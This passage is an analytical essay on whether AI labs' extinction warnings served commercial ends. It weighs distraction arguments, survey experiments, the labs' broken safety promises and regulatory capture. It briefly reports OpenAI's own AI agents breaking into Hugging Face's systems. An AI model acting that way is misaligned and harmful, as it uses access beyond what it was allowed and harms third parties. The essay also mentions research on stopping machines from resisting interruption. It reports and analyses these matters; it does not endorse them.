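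The most recent version of this argument is *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, a commentary by Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, published in October 2026 after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Coxon had insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026) replies that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not". He argues that a machine that could wipe out civilisation could surely also handle work emails, and that nothing sounds more powerful, which suits the most valuable companies in history because they need to be selling the most powerful technology in history.

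Serazio deliberately leaves motive out of his argument, which makes it hard to refute but limits what it proves about Coxon or anyone else. The argument also fits poorly with his own study of more than seventy recent television commercials for AI, which found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The advertisers evidently want to reassure their customers. Fear might still work on investors, who are looking for enormous returns, but Serazio offers no evidence that it does.

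### Who plays the danger up, and who plays it down

Most leaders of the largest technology companies have played down fears about AI, though one would expect them to spread fear if it were good for business. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips behind the AI boom, told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Exceptions include Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who signed the extinction statement.

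Zuckerberg seems to have thought the warnings were bad for Facebook. Metz writes in *Genius Makers* that when Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014, he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by moving into AI. Warnings can also put off customers, and Serazio himself calls AI "deeply unpopular".

All this is a good answer to the claim that big technology companies invented the danger. It is a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI hyped the danger in 2015, because OpenAI had no product and badly needed attention, whereas Facebook had customers to lose and lawmakers to worry about. DeepMind fits the hype reading poorly, since it belonged to Google and mostly told the public to stay calm.

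Altman's change of tone fits a more specific charge, that he used talk of the danger while he needed idealists and dropped it once he needed customers. In an interview shortly before the board briefly removed him in November 2023, he said "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." But he had signed the extinction statement only six months earlier, when ChatGPT was already a huge commercial success, and someone dropping the subject for commercial reasons would have had cause not to sign it. He may also have become more hopeful as he saw how the systems behaved.

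The fear is also older than the companies. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and Altman published his bleak blog post about three months before he first suggested an AI lab to Musk. Altman is unlikely to have invented his worry to staff OpenAI, unless he was already planning the lab that winter, though he could still have used a sincere worry to recruit people.

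### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Some critics think the warnings also helped the labs by drawing attention away from harm that AI was already doing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and the loss of privacy. The worry goes back at least to 2016, when Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo wrote in *Nature* about a "blind spot" in AI research. But Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had already called existential risk a distraction in 2015, which seems at odds with the idea that the distraction was supposed to protect labs like his.

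Swoboda and colleagues lay the argument out in steps. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- more hype and investment
- policy debates in which technology executives dominate and call for self-regulation
- companies steering public discussion towards future risks
- politicians concentrating their proposals on what AI may do later

The second premise is that if the talk of danger has these effects, it distracts from dealing with real harms today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of them.

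Swoboda and colleagues reply that even if the talk did bring in more investment, some of that money could go towards fixing current problems. Distraction is therefore not inevitable, though this doesn't show that companies spent the money that way. The last two effects are closer to what the critics mean. But the total attention people give to AI can grow, so a politician who starts to worry about extinction may think less about something unrelated, or may become more interested in AI's other harms.

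In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how such warnings affect ordinary people. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

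Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The extinction headlines did raise concern about extinction. On a five-point scale, they increased the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on concern about immediate harms were less consistent:

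| Rating of immediate harms | First measurement | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (Study 1, P below 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (Study 2, P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (Study 2, P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

P is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of comparisons. Researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05. For the drop of 0.42 points in the second study, P was just above 0.05. A drop is what we would expect if the distraction argument were right, but it did not recur in the third and larger study, where each participant rated every statement instead of one picked at random. Participants in that study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms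 than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely, whichever headlines they had read.

It may be hard to keep people interested in extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns built around it have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and have trouble grasping exponential growth. If they are right, talk of extinction would also be a poor way to distract people for long.

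The experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or job losses. But participants read five headlines once, while the public has been hearing warnings from famous executives for more than a decade. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a parliament with time for one AI bill, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the results leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Hoes and Gilardi also did not study investors, or researchers choosing between two jobs, the people OpenAI's founders were trying to win over in 2015.

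## Did the labs keep the safety promises they made?

The labs mostly did not keep their promises. DeepMind and OpenAI made or obtained six main promises about safety and the public good between 2014 and 2023, and Google and OpenAI dropped or failed to meet four of them. A fifth, OpenAI's promise to help a rival close to AGI, has never been put into effect. The earliest promise was for an ethics board at Google, and outsiders could not find out whether it ever met. Some of the labs' safety work was real, though, and the broken promises may have been sincere when they were made.

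### What the charge of safety-washing requires

The word "safety-washing" comes from "greenwashing", which the environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined in the 1980s to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse towels to help the planet, which also saved the hotels money on laundry. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, brought the term to a wider audience, although people in AI ethics had been using it since at least 2018. Scholl's main example was the oil company Chevron, which spent little on a butterfly preserve in California and many millions on advertising it. He expected AI companies to do the same as safety attracted more money and attention.

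An organisation is safety-washing if it claims to take care, falls short of that claim, and gains something from the difference, such as recruits or goodwill. It can do this without lying. Scholl guessed that people who earnestly cared had put up some of the hotel signs, and a founder who is terrified of AI could likewise run a lab that safety-washes.

The hardest part of proving that an AI lab is safety-washing is showing that its conduct fell short. A company's carbon emissions can be measured, but experts disagree about what would make advanced AI safe, so critics can easily accuse a lab of safety-washing just because they dislike its approach. Judging a lab by its specific promises largely avoids this problem, because the lab set the standard itself.

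### DeepMind's ethics board

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of the technology. Neither company announced this. *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (Hurn, 2017) reports that the public learned of the board only through a leak to the news site The Information. The founders therefore probably did not think of the board as publicity. They had used some of their bargaining power with Google to get it.

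The decision to set up an ethics board still brought DeepMind and Google goodwill. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, reported that its researcher Stuart Armstrong had praised the decision as a positive step. Later that year Hassabis confirmed that he was setting up the board. "We're still playing Atari games currently," he said, laughing, but added that DeepMind was "on the first rungs of the ladder". 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*, which repeated his remarks from MIT Technology Review, called it "slightly reassuring" that Google was thinking seriously about the dangers. Nobody had yet said who would be on the board.

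Others were suspicious from the start. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* (February 2014), Lin and Selinger asked what could have worried DeepMind so much that it insisted on a board, and whether this was a basic precaution or a last desperate attempt to prevent human extinction. When Suleyman was asked about the board after his London talk in June 2015, he would not name the members. "We will make it public in due course," he said, as Business Insider reported.

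Nineteen months later DeepMind had still not done so. By then the *Guardian* had asked DeepMind and Google about the board several times and received one answer on the record. According to Hurn's article, DeepMind refused to say who was on the board, what it discussed or whether it had ever officially met.

Google and DeepMind gained a reputation for caution from a board that nobody else could assess. The board may have met and done useful work, and there can be good reasons to protect its members from outside pressure. But outsiders could check Suleyman's promise to name the members "in due course", and it was unfulfilled when the *Guardian* asked.

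DeepMind was more open about its health work. In 2016 it set up a panel to review its work with Britain's National Health Service. But Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* relayed a report that Google was closing the panel. In the same month, Google also cancelled a planned outside council on AI because of anger over some of its members.

### The attempt to gain independence from Google

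DeepMind's leaders also spent years asking Google for more autonomy. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had sought, among other options, a legal structure used by non-profit groups, because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they were trying to build. Google had ended the talks that April.

This broke no public promise, since DeepMind had never told the public that it would become independent. The talks are more useful as evidence of what the founders believed. They held the talks in private, so they could not have been trying to win public goodwill. But success would also have given them power, and people who wanted only power might have made the same request.

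### The bar on military use

When Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, he obtained another promise, that Google would never use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes. That promise was gone about ten years later, and *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that Google now sells services that include DeepMind's AI to militaries including those of the United States and Israel. Outsiders could not read the 2014 contract, but they could find out about the sales, and *Time* revealed those to Israel in 2024.

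Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised for the sake of his life's goal of building AGI. "No, I don't think so," Hassabis answered. He said that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take for granted that democratic values would win, so DeepMind needed to work with governments. He also said that anyone could now download fairly good AI models and use them for anything. DeepMind, he said, would concentrate on areas where it was the best in the world, such as cyber defence and biosecurity, and he thought helping there was arguably "a moral duty".

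These are serious reasons to reconsider a ban. Free models make it less useful for one company to hold back, since armies can get similar technology elsewhere. But that is a better argument that the ban had become ineffective than that Google should sell to armies. Cyber defence and biosecurity are also only part of what an army might do with Google's services.

Hassabis also said "Nothing's changed about our principles", saying that DeepMind had always required the benefits of its work to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. That is hard to accept, because the 2014 promise barred Google from selling DeepMind's AI to an army however large the benefits looked, while the test he described lets the company weigh the benefits and harms for itself each time.

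Events may have persuaded Hassabis, or he may have had little choice. Perrigo notes that AGI will require enormous computing power, which only a few companies have, and that this gives Google "more leverage over Hassabis than he might like to admit".

### OpenAI's openness and freedom from profit

The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’* describes OpenAI's original idea as providing its models openly to the public. The founders' wording in 2015 was slightly weaker. They wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that OpenAI would share any patents with the world.

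Anyone could check this promise against what OpenAI published, and it published less and less. In 2019 it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months, saying people might misuse it. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training data, citing both competition and safety. In 2025 OpenAI released two models for anyone to download, but not its most capable ones.

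On safety grounds, this change is not necessarily a betrayal. Sutskever had recommended it to his colleagues in early 2016, and Brockman had told *Wired* that it might happen. The mention of competition in 2023 is harder to defend, because the founders had not told the public they would protect a lead over rivals. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI that year, also complained of a "chilling effect" on publishing research about AI's dangers.

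The founders had also written that OpenAI would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They gave this as a reason to trust it, since researchers who didn't have to make money could concentrate on doing good. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could pay its first investors up to 100 times what they put in, and it removed the limit on profits when it restructured in 2025. *Sam Altman beat Elon Musk in the AI world’s biggest courtroom battle* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and that OpenAI raised another $122 billion in a round that closed in March 2026. That round alone raised about 900 times what the non-profit's donors had given in total. Musk asked a court to undo the restructuring, but lost because he had sued too late.

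OpenAI's promise to work without needing to make a financial return has failed more completely than any of the others. The non-profit still exists and kept formal control of the company in the restructuring, but investors have put in billions of dollars and expect a return.

### The promise to help a rival

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, a short statement of the principles it would follow. In the most unusual one, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It wanted to prevent a final race in which nobody had time for precautions. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

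Few companies promise to stop competing and help a rival, as OpenAI did, and keeping that promise would have meant giving up a great deal. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously enough and was close enough to building AGI for the promise to apply. If OpenAI kept competing, outsiders could hardly prove that it had broken its word.

Anthropic is the obvious test, since it presents itself as the lab most concerned with safety. Amodei said in 2025 that AGI could come as early as 2026, as Perrigo mentions. But "could" does not mean a better-than-even chance, and Amodei's forecast does not prove that Anthropic is close. In May 2026, Hassabis still expected AGI around 2030, too late for the two-year trigger. So OpenAI can reasonably say that the condition has not been met, and it has kept competing with both labs.

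Insiders also think the Charter no longer guides what OpenAI does, according to the newsletter Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation. By the same account, the board that had the power to dismiss the chief executive now consists of Altman's allies. If the insiders are right, the promise to step aside now depends on people who have little reason to keep it.

### A fifth of the computing power

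In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, under Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI more intelligent than people. The company wrote that it had no solution for "preventing it from going rogue". To show how serious it was, it promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". ("Compute" means computing power.)

OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team the 20% of its computing power it had promised, according to six people who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. They said the company gave the team far less in its quarterly budgets and routinely refused its requests for more. The *New Yorker*'s estimate, reported by Tech Brew, was about 1% or 2%, on the oldest hardware. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike both resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Leike wrote that "safety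 culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. The promise could have meant any of these:

- 20% in each of the four years
- 5% a year, making 20% in all
- 1% or 2% a year for three years, and most of the total in the fourth

A team that got 1% or 2% in its first year was far behind under the first reading of the promise but on schedule under the last. So even the researchers who were supposed to receive the compute could not have shown at the time that OpenAI was breaking its word. But OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, long before the fourth year, when it could have received the rest. Goldman and Kahn (2024) report that OpenAI merged the team into its broader research, so some of the work may have continued.

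The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it became worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman and then lost his influence. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The timing affects how sincere the promise looks. If the shortage followed the boardroom fight, the leaders may have meant the promise and then stopped caring about a team whose head had turned against them. If the team was short of compute from the start, they may never have planned to keep the promise.

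### How the promises turned out

| Promise | Could an outsider check it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics board at Google, 2014 | No: DeepMind kept its members and work secret | Unknown; DeepMind would not say whether it had met |
| No military use of DeepMind's AI, 2014 | Partly: the contract was private, but sales came to light | Dropped |
| Open publication by OpenAI, 2015 | Yes | Largely dropped, partly for safety reasons |
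| No need for financial return, 2015 | Yes | Dropped in stages from 2019 |
| Help for a rival close to AGI, 2018 | Hardly: OpenAI judges the conditions | Not put into effect |
| 20% of compute for alignment, 2023 | No: OpenAI gave no method of counting and no figures | Not met, according to six insiders |

OpenAI gave up two promises that were easy to check, openness and independence from investors. It did so publicly, and faced few consequences beyond criticism and a failed lawsuit.

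### The case for the labs

The labs' main defence is that circumstances changed. By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that donations would not bring in enough money. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers argued that competition with Google DeepMind made a commercial structure unavoidable. A non-profit that kept its promise and fell years behind would have had little influence over how others built AGI.

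That is a reasonable defence of taking the money, but it assumes that OpenAI had to stay among the leaders. OpenAI had said in its Charter that it was willing to give up the lead for safety. If a lab may drop a promise whenever keeping it would mean falling behind, the promise offers no protection in a close race, which is the situation people worry about most.

The other defence is that both labs did real safety work, much of it in public. In 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned vague fears into practical questions, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from breaking a vase in its way. The same year, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, who had praised the ethics board, published a method for letting people interrupt a learning machine without teaching it to resist.

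In 2017 the two rival labs worked together on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which Legg co-wrote. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better clip in each pair. The system learned to predict these choices and then trained the robot to do what the person would prefer. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip, which is very hard to specify in code. Even the short-lived Superalignment team produced a paper, on using a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one.

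The strongest form of the safety-washing charge, that the concern was all for show, is false, because a lab that cared only about its image could have done much less than this research. But some of the research also had commercial value. OpenAI later used a version of the 2017 method to make ChatGPT follow instructions, which helped make it a successful product. Safety research is therefore weaker evidence of the labs' motives than if it had only cost them money. Nor does doing it excuse a lab for breaking a different promise. By August 2024 nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety had left, according to Fortune.

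### What a broken promise can show

A broken promise is weak evidence that the person who made it was lying, because sincere people also break promises, especially when keeping them requires giving up far more than they expected. It is much better evidence that the promise was never binding.

A broken promise can be weak evidence that a founder was insincere but strong evidence that the promise was unenforceable, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a lab turns out to need billions of dollars, and its founder has a 70% chance of dropping a promise to avoid investors if sincere and a 90% chance if insincere. A reader who first thought the founder 50% likely to be sincere should lower that only to about 44% when the promise fails. Now suppose labs break 80% of unenforceable promises but only 10% of binding ones, meaning those that an independent board, a penalty or something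 else could force them to keep. A reader who first thought the promise 50% likely to be unenforceable should raise that to about 89%.

How soon a promise fails also matters. Hassabis's ban on military use failed over about a decade in which AI and world politics changed a great deal. Its failure is almost no evidence of what he believed in 2014, whereas his insistence on the ban during the sale suggests that he cared. The compute pledge failed within ten months, under the same chief executive and while OpenAI was growing richer, so its failure is harder to blame on changed circumstances.

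Even so, a company can break a promise that some of its leaders meant, because others control the budget. Sutskever led the team and was probably sincere about the promise, but other executives decided how much compute the team got. Kahn reports that Bob McGrew, a vice-president of research, told the team when its requests were turned down, and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

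In 2026 Altman told the *New Yorker* that he did not feel at home with much traditional thinking about AI safety. He said OpenAI would keep running safety projects, or at least "safety-adjacent" ones, as Tech Brew reports. This differs sharply from his 2015 proposal to write safety rules into the bylaws. But it is evidence of what he thinks now, and his views could have changed over the decade.

### The departures of 2026

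David Robinson was unusually well placed to see the gap between what OpenAI said about safety and what it did. In his three and a half years there, he helped draft its framework for dangerous capabilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). In October 2026 he announced in *The Atlantic* that he had quit because the company's culture was broken.

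Robinson complained that OpenAI moved too hastily. The company releases systems and improves the safeguards when problems appear, a practice it calls "iterative deployment". He argued that this guarantees failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. His main example was OpenAI's failure to stop its own AI agents from breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He wanted labs to work like nuclear power plants, with enough layers of protection that one human mistake could not cause a disaster. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aircraft or reactor safety.

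Robinson called his colleagues smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices", as quoted by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. He did not accuse them of pretending to care. If he is right, OpenAI's conduct fell short of its public claims without anyone intending to deceive. He disclosed that he had hired a publicity firm, and he joined OpenAI too late to know what the founders had meant in 2015.

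Two days before his essay appeared, OpenAI said it had fired three other researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that all three had been posting about AI safety in the preceding weeks, and that the case involved work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety, and that the company defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust". Both sides could be right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule and still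 be correct about the company.

OpenAI replied to Robinson that it was strengthening security in its research, expanding its work with outside evaluators and monitoring its models more closely. "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," a spokesman said. Some evidence supports this. Fortune reported in August that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and in the week of Robinson's essay the company shelved the launch of a version of its Astra model that had failed safety tests. The pause fits Robinson's description of a company that acts after something goes wrong, but the shelved launch does not, because OpenAI found the problem itself before the public could use the model.

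## Were the leaders preparing rules that would favour their own companies?

Altman and Musk both asked for AI regulation before OpenAI had anything to sell. Neither got it, and their proposals would have burdened mainly Google. The charge of seeking favourable rules is stronger against OpenAI's later conduct, though in a different form from the one critics usually present. From 2022 on, the company called for regulation in general while resisting several of the rules that lawmakers wrote. The charge hardly applies to DeepMind's founders in the early period, since Hassabis thought in 2015 that it was much too early to regulate.

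### What the charge requires

Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to serve their own interests. The idea comes from a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler, although he never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit", and he rejected the belief that governments regulate simply to correct market failures. A government can give a company money, and it can also keep newcomers out of the company's market, which the company can't do by itself.

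An anniversary essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a milder version from the economist Sam Peltzman, in which rules can do some good for health or safety and still favour large firms. Drug companies in the United States must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which established firms can afford much more easily than small ones. The banking reforms of 2010 had a similar effect, and many smaller banks left the business.

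A rule can favour large companies simply by costing every company the same amount. Suppose a compulsory safety audit costs every AI lab $10 million a year. A lab with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. The large lab might welcome the audit for that reason alone, but the audit might still prevent a disaster.

To make the charge stick against a lab leader, a critic has to show that:

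- the leader sought a particular rule
- the rule would have cost rivals more than it cost the leader's own company
- the leader used warnings about AI to get it

Critics can make this charge without showing that the warnings were insincere. Economists use the example of American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because the laws increased their sales. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies this example to new technologies. It argues that lawmakers know little about them, so sincere campaigners can focus lawmakers on certain harms, and lobbyists can then shape the resulting rules in their own favour. A lab's founder could fill both roles, believing the warnings and also benefiting from the rules.

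### Altman's proposals of 2015

Altman published *Machine intelligence, part 2*, the second of his two posts on the subject, in early March 2015. In it he called on the US and every other government to regulate the development of superhuman AI. He wanted a new agency for this in America, because he thought the government had lost the trust of the technology industry. Ideally, he wrote, regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Dataconomy's headline, *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015), presented him as joining a trend.

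| Proposal | Who would have paid or gained |
|---|---|
| Look worldwide for groups that are training a significant machine intelligence or getting help from one | Governments would do most of the work |
| Have companies show regulators their current capabilities, without revealing their methods | Labs working on such AI, DeepMind above all |
| Past a certain checkpoint, require safeguards such as computers cut off from networks, human approval of each round of self-improvement and outside review of code | The leading lab first |
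| Require the first superhuman AI to harm nobody, detect any others and otherwise have no effect on the world | Whoever won the race, who would get little from winning |
| Fund research by groups that comply, especially on safety | A gain for any safety-minded lab |
| Work out a long-term plan for living with such machines | Nobody in particular |

Stigler's theory is about established firms that want to keep others out. Altman had no AI lab in March 2015, and the established firm was Google. The rules he proposed could still have helped him, because less than three months later he proposed a lab to Musk and said it would be good for "someone other than Google" to build AI first. A newcomer would have benefited from safeguards that slowed the leading firm and from public money for careful research.

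The rules Altman proposed would have been a poor way to favour OpenAI. The checkpoint depended on what a system could do, so OpenAI would have faced it too if it caught up, and the winner of the race would have had to build a machine that did almost nothing. Altman also expected start-ups backed by venture capital to comply, which would have included those that Y Combinator funded. He did want the rules to produce "minimal drag on innovation", as an investor would. He was not optimistic that the safeguards would stop anything except accidents.

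He thanked several people for reading his drafts, "especially Dario", meaning Dario Amodei, who then worked for Andrew Ng at Baidu and now heads Anthropic. Amodei and Ng later became prominent on opposite sides of the dispute over regulatory capture.

### The delayed letter

Altman and Musk were also planning a public letter on regulation. In his email of 24 June 2015 about his plan for the lab, Altman advised Musk to wait "for this to get going". Altman would then release the letter with a message saying that, now that they were doing this, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed for safety. He was happy to leave Musk's name off the letter and suspected that more people would support it once it was out. Musk replied "Agree on all", according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

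Altman and Musk meant to get their own lab running before they asked for limits on anyone, which may look self-serving. An innocent explanation is that people take a call for limits more seriously when the caller would have to obey them. Altman had told Musk in May that the lab would "comply with/aggressively support all regulation", but he risked nothing by saying this to Musk, who wanted regulation.

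OpenAI's founders did not mention regulation when they announced the lab that December. If they planned to obtain protective rules, they did very little about it. The email is more awkward for Altman because it shows he was willing to delay an appeal to governments until it fitted the lab's launch, even though he had recently called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence and asked governments to act.

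### Musk's appeals to Obama and the governors

According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, quoted by Greenspun in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, Barack Obama agreed to see Musk alone in May 2015, and Musk explained the risk and suggested regulation. "Obama got it," Musk recalled, but Musk realised that the president would not act. He told the story again at the 2026 trial, saying he "really just wanted to warn him about AI", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). He also recalled his brother calling his constant talk about AI safety "a buzzkill".

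Musk is the source for both accounts. A reader who commented on Greenspun's post thought Musk had only ever wanted to slow everyone else down so that he could come out on top. That motive is more plausible after he founded xAI than in May 2015, when he had no AI lab. He did, however, have a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, whose company any rules would have affected first.

On 15 July 2017, Elon Musk spoke to America's state governors at their summer meeting in Rhode Island. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (Morris, 2017) reports that he called for swift government intervention in AI and told the governors that he had access to the most advanced AI. He wanted fewer rules, however, where they hurt his business. *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* (AppleMagazine, 2017) notes that earlier in the same session he had asked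 some of the governors to lift the laws that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers.

Musk's proposal for AI was modest, though. He wanted an agency that would first "gain insight into the status of AI activity" and write safety rules only once it understood the situation. Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark (2017), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, complained that the press had overlooked this part of his remarks. An agency that began by asking questions would have placed little burden on Google, and it would have asked OpenAI and Tesla the same questions.

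Many AI researchers disliked the idea of regulating AI. In Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, Oren Etzioni said AI needed regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". He thought the public needed better information instead of a new regulator. The futurist Martin Ford thought Musk's fears were legitimate but probably 30 to 50 years early, and worried that restrictions would hold America back against China. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, called Musk alarmist but wanted governments to start regulating at once. He was concerned about the "stupid AI" already in use, including biased algorithms and autonomous weapons, and doubted that technology companies could be left to regulate themselves.

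Subbarao Kambhampati, who headed the main association of AI researchers, said "Mr. Musk's megaphone" was distorting the debate, according to Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk’s Warnings About Artificial Intelligence*. François Chollet, a researcher at Google, thought AI made a few existing threats worse but doubted it created new ones. Zuckerberg also quarrelled with Musk that month. He answered Musk's jibe about his limited understanding by mentioning a prize that a Facebook AI paper had just won, as Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence Again* (2017) reports.

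These critics said that Musk was wrong, too early or distracting people, but not that he was trying to protect his companies. Rodney Brooks came closest to saying so when he told an audience at MIT, "Let's talk about regulation of the self-driving system on his Teslas," as Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* reported.

### The licensing proposal of 2023

By the spring of 2023 OpenAI had the most popular AI product in the world, and Altman was asking for regulation for the first time as the head of an established firm. On 16 May he proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. The senators were friendly. Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules himself, and Altman answered that he loved his current job.

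The following week, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". The blog Jabberwocking concluded that OpenAI was offering to regulate only a technology perhaps 20 years away, and called the proposal "pie in the sky". The three founders thought superintelligence might arrive within ten years, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs* (2023). On either estimate, the plan would have done little to restrict what OpenAI was selling that year.

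Accusations of regulatory capture became common that autumn. In October Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies did not want to compete with open-source AI, and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". At about the same time Yann LeCun, by then chief AI scientist at Facebook's parent company Meta, named Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as people attempting regulatory capture. Hassabis said he disagreed with most of this. Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng that his departure from Google did not fit the idea of a conspiracy by big companies.

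LeCun had a point about the likely effect of licensing. A lab that keeps its model on its own computers can withdraw it if a regulator revokes the licence. Meta let anyone download its models, so it could not have withdrawn the copies. A licensing rule might therefore have ended Meta's whole strategy but only added some paperwork for OpenAI. But Meta's interest in defeating the proposal was as strong as OpenAI's interest in passing it. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study of corporate influence by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, questions the sincerity of some accusations of capture that "seem to serve their own interests", and cites LeCun among its examples.

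### What OpenAI lobbied for

| Date | Proposed rule | Position |
|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Government oversight of superhuman AI | Altman proposed it |
| September 2022 | Treating general-purpose AI as "high-risk" in the European Union's AI Act | OpenAI argued against it |
| May 2023 | A US licence for the most capable AI | Altman proposed it |
| August 2024 | SB 1047, a California safety bill | OpenAI opposed it |
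| May 2025 | Government approval before the release of powerful AI | Altman called it "disastrous" |

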